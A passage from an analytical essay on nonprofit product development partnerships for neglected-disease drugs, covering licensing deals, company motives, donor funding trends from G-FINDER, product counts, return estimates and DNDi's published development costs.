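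A PDP has to accept worse terms when the company has already spent a lot on the drug. Presidio, an American company, owned the patents on ravidasvir, a hepatitis C drug that had reached a Phase 3 trial by the time DNDi began negotiating in 2015. DNDi agreed to royalties for the first time. Manufacturers pay Presidio 4 or 7 percent of net sales, depending on the country's income, but only where it has patents. *Alternative Pharmaceutical Innovation Models in Competitive Markets* adds that Presidio also receives all the trial data and could use them to get the drug approved in rich countries, where it kept the commercial rights. DNDi needed those trials anyway, so sharing the data helped it get the licence at little extra expense, though donors might reasonably dislike paying for trials that help a company sell its drug in rich countries. The drug initially sold in Malaysia for under $300,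 while Swissinfo gives $11,000 as the price of a patented alternative.

### Price, supply and what happens if the firm leaves

DNDi defines an affordable price in its contracts as "the lowest sustainable price". In practice this means the cost of production plus a margin, which it negotiates drug by drug. The price does not need to repay the cost of research, because donors have already paid for much of it. This method gives a manufacturer little reason to cut costs that it can pass on, and the manufacturer knows those costs better than DNDi does. DNDi tries to help manufacturers make their drugs more cheaply, and its ability to license a competitor presumably helps too.

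A contract can instead set a maximum price. In 2004 DNDi and Sanofi agreed to develop a pill combining two malaria drugs, artesunate and amodiaquine. *Innovative public-private partnerships to maximize the delivery of anti-malarial medicines* describes the terms. Public and nonprofit buyers would pay less than $1 for an adult's treatment and less than $0.50 for a child's. Sanofi did not patent the pill, which meant giving up the legal monopoly that normally lets a company charge a high price. It could still earn something from private sales, though for seven years it paid 3 percent of that revenue to DNDi, which put the money into a risk management plan for the drug.

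If a company leaves, the PDP's most important protection is a licence that the company cannot revoke. DNDi's templates also cover termination and the transfer of technology to another manufacturer. But a legal right to make a drug does not guarantee supply, because a new manufacturer has to learn the process, satisfy regulators and find enough buyers to make production worthwhile. Finding buyers is hard for a drug like fexinidazole, which Sanofi gives away.

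DNDi can get companies to accept these terms because it brings expertise and money for trials, and so takes on some of the risk. Childs argues that governments could demand much more, since they spend far more on research, and criticizes them for attaching weak conditions or none to much of their COVID-19 funding. *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), published by DNDi, offers DNDi's contract terms as a model. The agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, calls on countries to have policies on access terms in publicly funded research contracts for pandemic products. A funder can negotiate such terms more easily in a grant or contract than through a tax credit that every firm with qualifying spending can claim.

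### Why companies take part

*A Breakthrough in R&D for Neglected Diseases* (Moran 2005) is the most useful study of companies' motives. Moran's team at the London School of Economics counted the drug projects for neglected diseases under way at the end of 2004, interviewed companies about why they took part, and compared partnerships against companies and public bodies working alone. The researchers had expected to find that companies would not do this work without new commercial incentives.

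Moran's team found 63 projects for neglected diseases, far more activity than in the previous two decades, although governments had introduced few new incentives. Partnerships ran 47 of them, or three-quarters. This count treats WHO's tropical disease research programme as a partnership, although it is not a separate nonprofit. Large companies worked on 32 projects, alone or with a partnership. Smaller companies and academic researchers worked with partnerships on most of the rest. Only about a third of the partnerships' projects were traditional one-to-one deals with a large company.

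The large companies did not expect to make money from these drugs, and had agreed to supply poor patients at not-for-profit prices. Moran gives three reasons for their interest. They wanted to protect their reputations after growing public criticism, they had ethical concerns, and they saw strategic benefits, such as a foothold in emerging markets or access to skilled researchers at low cost.

Companies also found a cheaper way to take part after 2000. Before then, a large company might pay for a few expensive projects in late development. Companies later concentrated on discovery, which costs less and suits their skills, and relied on partnerships to help with the rest. The partnership subsidized the trials and knew how to run them in poor countries. It also shared the risk of testing drugs in children and pregnant women, where a company could face heavy liability. The company then made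 the drug and sold it without a mark-up. Moran calls this the "no profit–no loss model" because the company gives up profit on the drug but its shareholders avoid a large loss.

Small companies mostly wanted to make money, and some could do so from sales. Zentaris, which developed miltefosine for leishmaniasis, told Moran that the market would be negligible for a big company but was "a good economic scale for us". Others hoped to learn something useful for their main business, such as whether a new technology worked. They usually needed a partnership to cover all their costs, and would probably have stopped without that funding. Contract research companies, which run tests and trials for a fee, worked on a third of the partnerships' projects.

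This suggests a change to the inequality for a commercial drug, p × R > C. Let B be the value to the company of a better reputation, useful knowledge and other side benefits, and D the part of the cost that donors pay. The company takes part if

p × R + B > C − D

A large company that has promised to sell at cost makes about zero profit from sales. It limits its own costs by working mainly on discovery, while donors pay for much of the trials. Indirect benefits to the company have to make up for the costs that remain. A contractor doesn't need these benefits because its fee covers its costs and some profit.

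PDPs do pay firms. From 2000 to 2004, two-thirds of the partnerships' research spending went to industry, split almost equally between large and small companies, and the other third went to academic researchers. Funding these nonprofits therefore overlaps with subsidizing firms, but differs in that a PDP pays for specified work, such as a safety study or a batch of tablets.

Moran's evidence on motives comes largely from the companies themselves, which would rather talk about ethics than about tax or publicity. But they also admitted to caring about their reputation, which is not a very flattering motive, and they had agreed to give up their profits, so I see no good reason to reject her account. However, her account is old and predates the American priority review voucher.

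Moran argued that if large companies were already working at no profit, a government that offered them billion-dollar rewards might mostly pay for work they would have done anyway. It could also turn not-for-profit projects into for-profit ones. She thought the money would do more through partnerships, or through incentives for small companies, which do respond to these markets.

### Novartis and the Medicines for Malaria Venture

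Coartem, a malaria drug from the Swiss company Novartis, shows how a partner can help improve a company's drug. Moran judged that only one of 13 drugs that companies had developed alone, albendazole for parasitic worms, had become widely accessible and useful in poor countries. The original version of Coartem was among the other 12. Novartis had registered it as a four-dose course for adults and for children over 10 kilograms. It then worked with WHO's research programme on a version for children, which Moran considered Africa's first safe, effective and suitable new malaria drug in many years.

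That still left out the smallest babies, so Novartis and MMV developed Coartem Baby for infants weighing from 2 kilograms to just under 5. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, approved it in 2025 under a procedure that lets eight African countries speed up their own approvals. WHO prequalified it in April 2026 (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*). Pharmaceutical Technology reported that Novartis would sell it mainly on a not-for-profit basis. Newborns are a small part of a market that already brings in very little money, so there was little commercial reason to make a separate product for them.

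The partners' other drug, ganaplacide-lumefantrine (GanLum), is a bigger scientific step. Most current treatments, including Coartem, rely on artemisinin derivatives, to which malaria parasites are becoming partly resistant. Ganaplacide is a new type of molecule that works differently. According to *New Malaria Drug Candidate Exceeds Cure Rate for Standard ACTs* (Sassmannshausen, 2025), Novartis found it by testing 2.3 million compounds in San Diego, with funding from MMV and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Donors were in effect paying to use a company's compounds and machines because it would have been very expensive for MMV to build its own.

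The Phase 3 trial ran from March 2024 to June 2025 at 34 sites in 12 African countries and enrolled more than 1,600 adults and children. The researchers randomly assigned patients to GanLum or Coartem and checked for parasites four weeks later, using genetic tests to tell a failed treatment from a new infection. GanLum cured 97.4 percent of patients and Coartem 94 percent. The analysis counted people who dropped out or had missing test results as failures, so the true rates are probably higher.

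The trial only had to show that GanLum was about as good as Coartem. Its main advantages should be that it helps where artemisinin stops working and that it is simpler to take, with one dose a day instead of two over three days. It is not yet a treatment for the youngest patients. The researchers had planned to include children from 5 kilograms, but raised the minimum to 10 kilograms and two years of age because they could not find enough smaller patients quickly.

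After the results came out in November 2025, Novartis said it would apply for approval soon (MedCity News, 2025). MMV hoped countries would have the drug within 12 to 18 months. In July 2026, Novartis still listed the drug in Phase 3 and apparently planned to file in 2026. Under its agreements with MMV, Novartis will supply the drug to low- and middle-income countries on a "largely not-for-profit" basis.

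Novartis has other public support for GanLum. EDCTP's *KALUMA trial confirms safety and efficacy of next-generation malaria therapy* mentions that the FDA has given the drug orphan status, which can bring a tax credit for trials. A tax subsidy and a partnership can support the same drug. MMV and Wellcome had already helped to pay for GanLum's discovery, so the tax subsidy should not get credit for the whole project.

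### Pretomanid and the TB Alliance

The TB Alliance developed the tuberculosis drug pretomanid without a large company as its partner. Chiron, a Californian biotech company, had acquired the compound, then called PA-824, by buying another firm. The drug had looked promising in animals, but Chiron did not want to pay for its development. Craig Wheeler, who ran Chiron's drug business, said that in most companies "programs like TB fall to the bottom" (Bloomberg's *Chiron Licenses Compound to TB Drug Development Group*).

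In February 2002 Chiron gave the TB Alliance an exclusive worldwide licence to develop the compound for tuberculosis. TB Alliance's *A Hard Sale* describes an initial payment to Chiron, of an undisclosed amount, and further payments if the drug progressed in trials. Chiron gave up royalties in poor countries. In return, it kept an option to make and sell the drug in rich countries, which BioCentury's *Chiron* also reports, and might receive royalties on sales there. The deal was good for Chiron because it could wait for someone else to find out whether the drug worked before deciding whether to sell it.

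The TB Alliance had about $40 million in cash at the time and hoped to have a drug by 2010. It hired contractors for the work and managed the project itself, without a formal development partner. The American regulator approved pretomanid in 2019. Sullivan names only one other drug, moxidectin for river blindness, that a nonprofit developed without the usual company partner. His own organization, Medicines Development for Global Health, began distributing moxidectin in Ghana in January 2025 without even a generic manufacturer as a partner.

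The TB Alliance needed companies to make and sell pretomanid. It licensed the drug to Mylan, a generic manufacturer that is now part of Viatris, and then to several others. According to Keeping the Promise's *New TB Drug Approved to Treat the Deadliest Forms of TB*, these included Macleods, Lupin and Hongqi, and the licences created generic competition straight away. The alliance also gave Remington, a Pakistani company, a royalty-free licence (Practical Patient Care's *Non-profit drug developer partners with leading manufacturer of medicine in Pakistan*).

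Competition did not make the treatment cheap at first. When WHO recommended a four-drug version of the six-month pretomanid treatment, it cost much more than the treatment countries were already using. In December 2022 Viatris cut its price for pretomanid by 34 percent in more than 130 countries. MedAccess' *Viatris* explains that the company did so in return for a sales volume guarantee. Non-exclusive licences let other manufacturers enter a market, but those manufacturers may stay out if they don't know how much they will sell. Donors may have to fund a drug's development and then use a form of pull funding to lower its price.

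### Losing industry partners

DNDi had 15 pharmaceutical partners in 2015 and has five now. That comparison may slightly exaggerate the decline, because DNDi launched its Booster with eight companies in 2015, which may have made that year unusually good. But the decline extends beyond DNDi. Over the past decade, several large companies have announced that they would stop research on infectious diseases because of poor returns. Drug companies' spending on neglected-disease research fell 24 percent, from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, according to Impact Global Health's annual G-FINDER survey, cited by Swissinfo.

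Partnerships can lose access to expertise even when they keep the drug. The compound behind GARDP's new gonorrhoea treatment came from AstraZeneca, which closed the unit working on it and transferred the compound to a spin-off called Entasis. The project survived, but such a transfer does not guarantee that the people who know the compound will stay with it. Emma Hannay, MMV's chief strategy officer, worries about losing expertise more generally, since much of the world's expertise in diseases of poverty is inside drug companies. Swissinfo reports that nonprofits have to pay significantly more to build their own expertise, but gives no figure.

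DNDi partly blames how others judge companies. The Access to Medicine Index ranks 20 large drug companies on what they do for people in low- and middle-income countries, and many institutional investors pay attention to it. Laurent Fraisse, DNDi's research director, complains that it gives too little weight to research, so a company can do well by donating drugs it already has, which is much cheaper than looking for new ones. The Access to Medicine Foundation, which compiles the index, replied that it assesses research as well as governance and product delivery, and that donations do not make up for a lack of research.

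The foundation's reply addresses the charge that companies can replace one with the other, but not the complaint about how much research should count. Fraisse has a point if Moran was right about motives. A company that takes part for its reputation will look for the cheapest way to improve it, and B in the inequality depends on what investors and the public reward. Changing the index would probably not bring back a company that has closed its infectious-disease laboratories, but it might influence one that is deciding whether to keep them.

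The partnerships are trying to replace some of the industry support they have lost. DNDi and GARDP share methods for checking a drug's quality and consistency in manufacturing, which industry partners used to handle. DNDi and MMV have set up a joint team to get products registered. These arrangements should help with the later stages of development, but the companies' compound libraries and the chemists who know them will be harder to replace. Fraisse said, "Innovating without pharma is possible, but we'd rather do it with them."

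## What donors pay and what the partnerships have produced

As drug companies do less of the work, donors have to pay for more of it. The best evidence on what they pay comes from G-FINDER, an annual survey of spending on neglected-disease research that started in 2007. Impact Global Health, a nonprofit formerly called Policy Cures Research, runs the survey with money from the Gates Foundation, which is also the largest donor to PDPs.

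### How G-FINDER counts the money

Governments, foundations, companies, universities and PDPs report each grant they paid or received, along with the disease, the type of product and the stage of research. Policy Cures Research's *2022 G-FINDER Neglected Disease report* (2023) describes how staff match the payments funders report against the receipts recipients report, and contact both if the two differ. They count money only when the funder pays it out, so a five-year pledge appears gradually. They also restate earlier years for inflation, so the figure for 2008 differs a little from one edition to the next.

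Company spending is harder to check because most of it is internal. Staff compare it with the firm's list of projects and with other firms' staff costs, then query anything outside the expected range. The published figures combine all the large companies into one total and all the small ones into another, so an outsider can't see what Novartis spent on malaria, though they can see what the British government gave DNDi.

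The survey covers research from basic science to studies of products already in use, but not the cost of delivering medicines to patients. Impact Global Health reports on COVID-19 and other emerging diseases separately. Some organizations do not reply, so a change in who takes part can look like a change in spending. For example, the 2021 total did not include spending by the Indian Council of Medical Research, which had contributed $42 million to early research in 2020.

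G-FINDER measures only spending. The institute keeps a separate tracker of products in development and on the market.

Its list of PDPs includes MMV, DNDi, IAVI and the TB Alliance, as well as FIND, which develops diagnostic tests, and IVCC, which works on mosquito control. Two of the largest, PATH and FHI 360, each received 16 percent of all PDP funding in 2021, but they are less typical. PATH is a big global health nonprofit for which product development is one activity among several. FHI 360 leads a network of HIV prevention trials with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency.

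G-FINDER puts public funds like EDCTP, which pass money on to researchers, in another category. It also appears to leave out the Gates Medical Research Institute, a nonprofit that the Gates Foundation set up to develop drugs and vaccines itself. Leaving it out would affect how one reads the recent decline.

### What the partnerships receive

Funders spent $4.17 billion on neglected-disease research in 2023, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). That was almost the same as in 2022 but nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak, adjusted for inflation. Governments paid 63 percent, their lowest share on record. Philanthropies paid about 22 percent and companies 15 percent.

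Funding for PDPs fell by $16 million, or 5 percent. It was the fifth fall in a row and took PDP funding to a record low, more than 60 percent below its peak in 2008. The size of the fall gives a rough total for 2023:

$16 million ÷ 0.05 − $16 million ≈ $300 million

Both figures are rounded, so the true total could be anywhere from about $265 million to $350 million. An estimate based on the Gates Foundation's grants also comes to around $300 million. Those grants rose by $12 million, or 9 percent, which implies they reached about $145 million, and they made up almost half of all PDP funding.

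PDPs therefore received about 7 percent of the money for neglected-disease research. This is compatible with Moran's finding that partnerships ran three-quarters of the drug projects at the end of 2004, because Moran counted drug projects, while G-FINDER also includes spending on vaccines, tests and basic research. Basic research alone cost $789 million in 2023, and universities and government laboratories do most of it. Companies also pay for part of many PDP projects.

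The money is unevenly spread among the partnerships too. In 2023, MMV received 22 percent of it, roughly $65 million, and IAVI received 20 percent, roughly $60 million.

### Why their funding fell

The Gates Foundation spent $775 million on neglected disease research in 2023, its highest total since 2009. But only about 19 percent of this went to PDPs, and its PDP grants were almost three-quarters below their 2008 peak. Much of its new money went to its own research institute for M72, a tuberculosis vaccine now in a large final trial.

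The Gates Foundation may no longer think PDPs are the best way to develop products, or it may just want more control over an expensive trial. Either way, a donor that funds developers directly has to find, compare and supervise them itself. Policy Cures Research worried that direct funding would put a bigger burden on donors and leave the field less coordinated. The foundation has enough scientific staff to do that work, but a small aid agency probably doesn't.

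Britain made the sharpest single cut. In 2021 it lowered its foreign aid target to 0.5 percent of national income, and its foreign ministry cut PDP funding by two-thirds, from about $132 million to $45 million. MMV lost 55 percent of its British funding and DNDi lost 65 percent. FIND lost 85 percent, but this overstates the damage because Britain had given it extra money during the pandemic.

COVID-19 also accounts for some of the fall. In 2020 and 2021, donors gave PDPs large sums to work on the new virus, which G-FINDER does not count as a neglected disease. Including that money, PDPs' total funding grew substantially in both years, even though their neglected-disease work shrank.

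Some of the earlier decline in funding followed disappointing results. In 2008 donors were spending heavily on microbicides, gels and rings that protect women from HIV. Spending on them has since dropped by more than 90 percent, and a monthly ring containing the drug dapivirine is still the only microbicide that regulators have approved. Funding for the International Partnership for Microbicides, the PDP that developed the ring, fell 73 percent between 2008 and 2021. Funding for HIV vaccines has also fallen, though more slowly, after several late-stage trials failed.

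In other cases, donors stopped paying because the research had succeeded. Spending on drugs for river blindness peaked in 2016 during trials of moxidectin and fell steeply once regulators approved it. The fall in total spending on clinical trials and later studies, from $1.6 billion in 2018 to $1.07 billion in 2023, is more worrying. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) points out that many candidates are reaching the expensive trial stage just as donors cut back.

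### Funding since 2023

Neglected-disease funding as a whole fell by a further $97 million in 2024, or about 2 percent. Anderson (2026), in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, reports what has happened to several of the PDPs' donors, and G-FINDER gives their starting points:

| Donor | Paid to PDPs in 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | About $145 million | Cut its PDP grants by nearly a quarter in 2024 |
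| Britain | $40 million | Gave 55 percent more in 2024, but is cutting all aid to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 |
| German research ministry | $4 million | Is dividing €50 million among five PDPs over six years |
| Australia | Nothing, because it was between funding rounds | Started a slightly larger round in 2024 |

The Gates Foundation cut its funding by about $35 million and Britain increased its funding by about $22 million, so the two largest donors together gave around $13 million less in 2024. Australia's new round would have made up some of that, and Impact Global Health also expected Dutch payments to recover. On these figures, total funding for PDPs probably did not fall sharply in 2024.

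The next year, 2025, looks worse. DNDi cut its research spending by 23 percent, and the American aid agency USAID closed. USAID had given PDPs about $50 million in 2021. Germany plans further cuts to its global health budget in 2027. G-FINDER reports each year's spending long after the year ends, so the full effect of these cuts will not be clear for some time.

### Counting the products

Policy Cures Research's tracker lists 183 products for neglected diseases that a regulator approved or WHO prequalified between 1999 and 2023. Business Quest, which republished the institute's findings, also reports 752 candidates still in development. The products include drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests, and they come from every kind of developer, including companies that worked without a PDP.

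In Keeping the Promise's *Amid Unprecedented Challenges, PDPs Continue to Develop and Deliver*, twelve PDPs claim 79 new health technologies since 2010. Dividing 79 by 183 would not give the PDPs' share of all new products, because the PDPs' list starts eleven years later than the tracker's and includes tests for COVID-19, which is not on the tracker's list of neglected diseases.

Credit is also hard to divide within a single product. Novartis had developed Coartem before it worked with MMV on the version for newborns, and a list of Novartis's achievements would include that version too. The PDPs reasonably count products they helped to develop, but that count doesn't show how many would not have been developed without a PDP.

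The number of people these products have reached is even less certain. The twelve PDPs say they have delivered 2.4 billion "treatments, tests, and other health tools". WHO uses the same figure for the number of people who have benefited. The PDPs' version is much more plausible. A child in a malarial area may need several treatments a year, so 2.4 billion treatments could easily have gone to a few hundred million patients.

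Most of the 79 products are not new molecules. Many are new combinations or children's versions of existing drugs, and others are tests or vaccines, for which the idea of a new chemical entity does not apply. PDPs have helped to bring at least six new chemical entities to approval or, in the case of the two sleeping sickness drugs, to a positive opinion from EMA:

- fexinidazole for sleeping sickness (DNDi, 2018)
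- tafenoquine for relapsing malaria (MMV with GSK, 2018)
- pretomanid for tuberculosis (TB Alliance, 2019)
- ravidasvir for hepatitis C (DNDi, 2021)
- zoliflodacin for gonorrhoea (GARDP, 2025)
- acoziborole for sleeping sickness (DNDi, 2026)

Moxidectin would be the seventh if the nonprofit that developed it counts as a PDP. Four of the six are for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Trouiller's team counted 16 such drugs for 1975 to 1999, and Cohen and colleagues counted 32. So the partnerships have produced few new molecules, even after a quarter of a century.

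This is partly because developing drugs takes time. All six new molecules arrived in 2018 or later, because DNDi opened only in 2003 and took 12 to 17 years to develop a new molecule. Ganaplacide, MMV's next new molecule, has finished its main trial. New molecules should arrive faster if donors keep paying for the trials.

The number of new molecules is also a poor measure of how much patients gained. NECT contained no new molecule, yet it made sleeping sickness much easier to treat. A malaria tablet that a toddler can swallow may save more lives than a new compound for a rare disease. The reason to count new molecules separately is that parasites become resistant to old drugs, and reformulating those drugs then doesn't help.

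Approval doesn't guarantee use either. Impact Global Health notes that plans for R21, a recently approved malaria vaccine, cover about 25 million doses, while the vaccine's full effect would require 200 million.

### Moran's forecast

In 2005 Moran predicted that partnerships would deliver six or seven drugs within five years. The prediction was bold because most of the partnerships were only a few years old and had produced little with their funding.

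By the end of 2010, they had produced at least six treatments:

- paromomycin, an old antibiotic, for visceral leishmaniasis in India (2006)
- artesunate with amodiaquine for malaria (2007)
- artesunate with mefloquine for malaria (2008)
- a version of Coartem for children that dissolves in water (2009)
- NECT for sleeping sickness (2009)
- sodium stibogluconate with paromomycin for visceral leishmaniasis in East Africa (2010)

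By this count, Moran was right. A stricter count might exclude NECT and the last treatment on the list, because each is a way of using two separate medicines together rather than a new product. That would leave four, which is still respectable for a drug development forecast.

None of the six contained a new active molecule, which helps explain why the forecast was accurate. Moran could see which projects were already in trials at the end of 2004, and combinations of familiar drugs fail less often than new compounds. The partnerships sensibly did the quick projects first, and they did not deliver a sixth new molecule until 2026.

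MMV's founding goal was one new antimalarial every five years from 1999, which would mean five by now. MMV has passed that number if new versions of old drugs count. But Ridley wanted to keep ahead of resistance, and by that standard the count is closer to one, with ganaplacide still awaiting approval. Tafenoquine does not really fill the gap, because doctors use it to prevent relapses of one kind of malaria, not to replace artemisinin.

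### The estimate of $405 for every dollar

In a 2024 study funded by the Gates Foundation, Policy Cures Research found that each dollar spent on neglected-disease research returns $405 in benefits to society. This is the most widely quoted figure for the value of this research. PATH, itself a PDP, gives the accompanying estimate of 40.7 million lives saved between 2000 and 2040, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa.

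Much of the $405 is a projection. Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* explains that the figure combines the effect of products from the past two decades with the expected effect of new ones up to 2040. The researchers expected another 182 products by then, so about half of the products they counted did not exist when they made the estimate.

The share of the benefits that lies in the future is probably more than half. New products spread slowly, and older ones go on saving lives while newer ones arrive. Suppose the number of lives saved each year rises in a straight line from zero in 2000 to its highest point in 2040. Then the share saved by the end of 2023 is

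(24 ÷ 41)² ≈ 34 percent

A straight-line estimate would put the lives saved so far at about 14 million, with 27 million still to come. The real path will differ, but it would have to be unusual for most of the benefits to have arrived already. The 27 million also depends on donors continuing to fund research and trials succeeding at a normal rate.

A ratio of this kind also depends on which costs it includes. A vaccine saves lives only after someone buys it, keeps it cold and pays a nurse to inject it, so an estimate that compares all its benefits with the cost of research alone overstates the return on research. Putting a dollar value on a life also adds uncertainty, and economists disagree about how to do this in poor countries.

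PDPs have used this figure to argue for more funding. After G-FINDER reported another weak year for funding in January 2025, TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) cited a return of "more than 400 to 1". But the estimate covers all neglected-disease research, including basic science, company projects and the large American spending on HIV vaccines. PDPs received about 7 percent of the money in 2023, and the overall ratio doesn't show whether their share produced a better or worse return than the rest.

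The $405 is also an average, and a donor with a million dollars to give needs to know what that million would achieve, which can be very different from the average. If past funders picked the most promising projects first, the next project will have a lower return. But the return might be unusually high if a good drug is waiting for money to run its final trial.

A study of MMV published in The Lancet Global Health in February 2026 is a better guide to the value of PDPs. pharmaphorum's *Mosquitoes, malaria, and UK R&D viral disease vaccine investment* (2026) reports that the study found a return of $13 for every dollar spent on antimalarial drug research, and that it was the first full economic evaluation of a PDP's return. The London School of Economics, Imperial College London and a consultancy worked on the study with MMV and the British foreign ministry. MMV has an interest in the result,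 and so does the ministry, which has funded MMV for years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 30. They cover different products and probably value health differently, so one does not refute the other. A donor deciding whether to fund a partnership should start from 13 rather than 405. Even if 13 is ten times too high, the research would still be worth more than it cost.

### Relying on a few donors

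A few funders pay for most neglected-disease research. In Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*, the researcher Nick Chapman said that two donors had provided two-thirds of all funding over the previous decade. The share was similar in 2023, when the NIH and the Gates Foundation together paid about 62 percent.

PDPs are in a similar position. The Gates Foundation and Britain provide around 60 percent of their money. The foundation alone provides nearly half, and in 2024 it cut its funding by nearly a quarter, which reduced the income of PDPs as a group by about 11 or 12 percent.

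DNDi's rule that no donor may provide more than a quarter of its budget is a good one, but hard to keep. When Britain changed its aid policy in 2021, it cut its grant to DNDi by $14 million, or 65 percent. This accounted for most of that year's $19 million (31 percent) fall in DNDi's neglected-disease funding. These figures imply that Britain had supplied about 35 percent of that funding the year before. DNDi may still have kept to its limit, which applies to its whole budget, including other work.

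A large donor can also change the direction of the whole field with one decision. Testing the M72 tuberculosis vaccine will cost around $500 million. In an earlier trial it prevented about half of tuberculosis cases, compared with roughly 45 percent for the existing vaccine, and Impact Global Health puts the chance that M72 is worse at about 30 percent. If it is only slightly better, it could still prevent up to two million deaths in India alone over 25 years. The gamble looks worth taking, but the institute also found that M72's two backers, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, had reduced their other neglected-disease spending over the previous two years. That leaves less money for diseases such as leishmaniasis, whose patients had no say in the decision.

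Short grants cause a different problem. *New funding for Global Health Product Development Partnerships*, from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO), lists ten organizations that won British funding in a competition. They include MMV, DNDi, the TB Alliance, IVCC, PATH and two university programmes. The awards began between November 2024 and September 2025 and all end in March 2028, but the minister for development only announced them in May 2026.

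The longest award therefore lasts less than three and a half years. A drug that took as long as acoziborole would need at least five such awards in a row. A PDP can't promise a contractor or a trial hospital that it will still have money in year four. It can fill gaps with reserves or unrestricted income, but both are harder to build up when funding is falling.

Germany's support is steadier but smaller. Its €50 million over six years, split evenly among five PDPs, is about €1.7 million a year for each. The same ministry gave PDPs $22 million in 2018 alone.

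### Natural selection among nonprofits

At the World Health Summit in Berlin in autumn 2026, Veronika von Messling, a senior official at the German research ministry, called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal". But she thought they had come to expect that a good PDP would always find funding, and she said this was a promise "that I don't think we can keep". According to Anderson, funders at the summit raised the idea of "natural selection" among the nonprofits.

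Around a dozen PDPs each have their own management, fundraisers and regulatory staff, and some work on the same diseases. A PDP that has stopped producing anything useful should not survive just because it is a charity, and donors have let PDPs close before. Two of the eight largest recipients of PDP money in 2008 no longer exist: Aeras, which worked on tuberculosis vaccines and ranked third, and OneWorld Health, which developed paromomycin for India and ranked eighth.

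Donors would have to choose which PDPs to fund, and they would find it hard to recognize a good one in time. By 2015 DNDi had been open for 12 years and had not produced a new molecule. A funder that judged it on that basis might have closed it three years before fexinidazole reached the EMA. Companies face the same long wait, but their investors can look forward to sales. A PDP competing for grants has an incentive to pick quick, safe projects, such as another combination of old drugs, and to leave the difficult ones to others.

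A funder could reduce this problem by checking whether a PDP stops weak projects early, whether its candidates meet their target product profiles, and how much its trials cost per patient. These measures are imperfect too, but they are available years before the final result.

The partnerships have started to reorganize voluntarily. GARDP (2026) reports that its agreement with DNDi and MMV, signed on 8 June, covers joint lobbying and communications as well as research. Nine days later, DNDi and MMV opened a joint regulatory team, the first of its kind between two PDPs, although both have been preparing applications to the same regulators for two decades. Sharing staff should save money, but the three have agreed only to explore going further. They would still be separate organizations asking many of the same donors for grants.

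GARDP and seven other PDPs have jointly asked the European Union to keep funding EDCTP, which pays for many of their trials in Africa.

### Who the partnerships answer to

Donors can stop funding a PDP if they are unhappy with its work, but its patients and most of their governments have no such power. Low- and middle-income countries provided $113 million for neglected-disease research in 2023, or 2.7 percent of the total, and $89 million of that came from India. Most of the $113 million went to basic research, and only 6 percent went to clinical development, where PDPs do much of their work.

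People in rich countries therefore mostly decide which diseases the partnerships work on and for how long. They have often chosen well, but their reasons can change even when patients' circumstances have not, as when Britain cut its aid budget.

Critics also have grounds to complain about the partnerships' secrecy. Few contracts between PDPs and companies are public, so taxpayers cannot easily tell what a company got in return for its compound, or whether the PDP could have bargained for a lower price. PDPs can reply that companies might not share their compounds without some confidentiality, and that PDPs are already more open than their partners. DNDi publishes audited accounts and its standard contract terms, and G-FINDER reports PDPs' income by name while keeping each company's spending anonymous.

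That reply is partly fair, but it compares PDPs with private firms, which spend their own money. An organization that depends on public grants should meet a higher standard. Publishing the main terms of each signed contract, such as price limits and the right to bring in another manufacturer, would probably do the partnerships little harm.

DNDi's director, Pizarro, largely agrees with the critics about power. In *Global health is in crisis*, Pizarro (2026) argues that poorer countries should have more influence over global health and more capacity to develop medicines themselves. For countries that cannot afford their own research systems, he suggests regional partnerships between badly affected countries, nonprofit developers, donors and companies. Britain's foreign ministry now says it supports partnerships that are basing more of their operations in the countries most affected.

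Moving offices and trials is easier than moving control over the budget. PATH argues that African governments should fund more of the research, because countries that pay can set their own priorities. South Africa spent about $133 million on health research between 2015 and 2024, mainly on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and COVID-19. Relative to the size of its economy, India already spends almost as much on neglected diseases as Britain does, at $2.46 per $100,000 of output compared with Britain's $2.61. South Africa and India could both pay for more trials of drugs that their own people need.

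This won't work for every disease. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has most of the world's sleeping sickness but only a few hundred reported cases a year, and its health ministry could reasonably spend its tiny budget on malaria, measles and other problems instead. If the world wants to eliminate sleeping sickness, foreign donors will probably have to keep paying for it.

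## Whether partnerships develop drugs more cheaply than companies

PDPs often present themselves to donors as a cheap way to develop drugs. Keeping the Promise's *PDPs Develop Cost-Effective Medical Innovations with High Returns on Investment* (2023) puts the cost of a new chemical entity, including failures, at €60 million to €190 million for DNDi and €1.2 billion for a private company, which is at least six times as much. It puts DNDi's cost of adapting an existing drug at €4 million to €32 million.

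The cost figures for PDPs and companies cover different kinds of work, and most of the gap disappears in a fairer comparison. If PDPs were that much cheaper, it would be a reason to fund them even for diseases that companies already work on.

### What DNDi's figures cover

DNDi has published what it spent on eight treatments, which few drug developers do. The amounts below are in millions of euros and exclude spending on failed projects.

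| Treatment | Before Phase 2 | Phase 2 to registration | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benznidazole for children with Chagas disease | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3 |
| NECT for sleeping sickness | None | 3.6 | 4 |
| Artesunate with amodiaquine for malaria | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Artesunate with mefloquine for malaria | 1.7 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Sodium stibogluconate with paromomycin for visceral leishmaniasis | None | 9.5 | 10 |
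| Four-in-one HIV treatment for children | 11.6 | 6.2 | 18 |
| Fexinidazole | 11.6 | 43.8 | 55 |
| Acoziborole | 27.8 | 30 (forecast) | 58 |

DNDi's first six treatments were cheap to develop because they reused drugs that doctors already knew, so DNDi could skip most of the early work. The two new molecules, fexinidazole and acoziborole, cost several times as much. Discovery and preclinical work cost €7.2 million for fexinidazole but €22.6 million for acoziborole, presumably because Hoechst's chemists had already made fexinidazole, while DNDi had to pay chemists to turn Anacor's compound into a usable drug.

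The late-stage figure for acoziborole was a 2019 forecast, made seven years before the DRC approved the drug, and the true cost may well be higher. DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* still gives the 2019 ranges.

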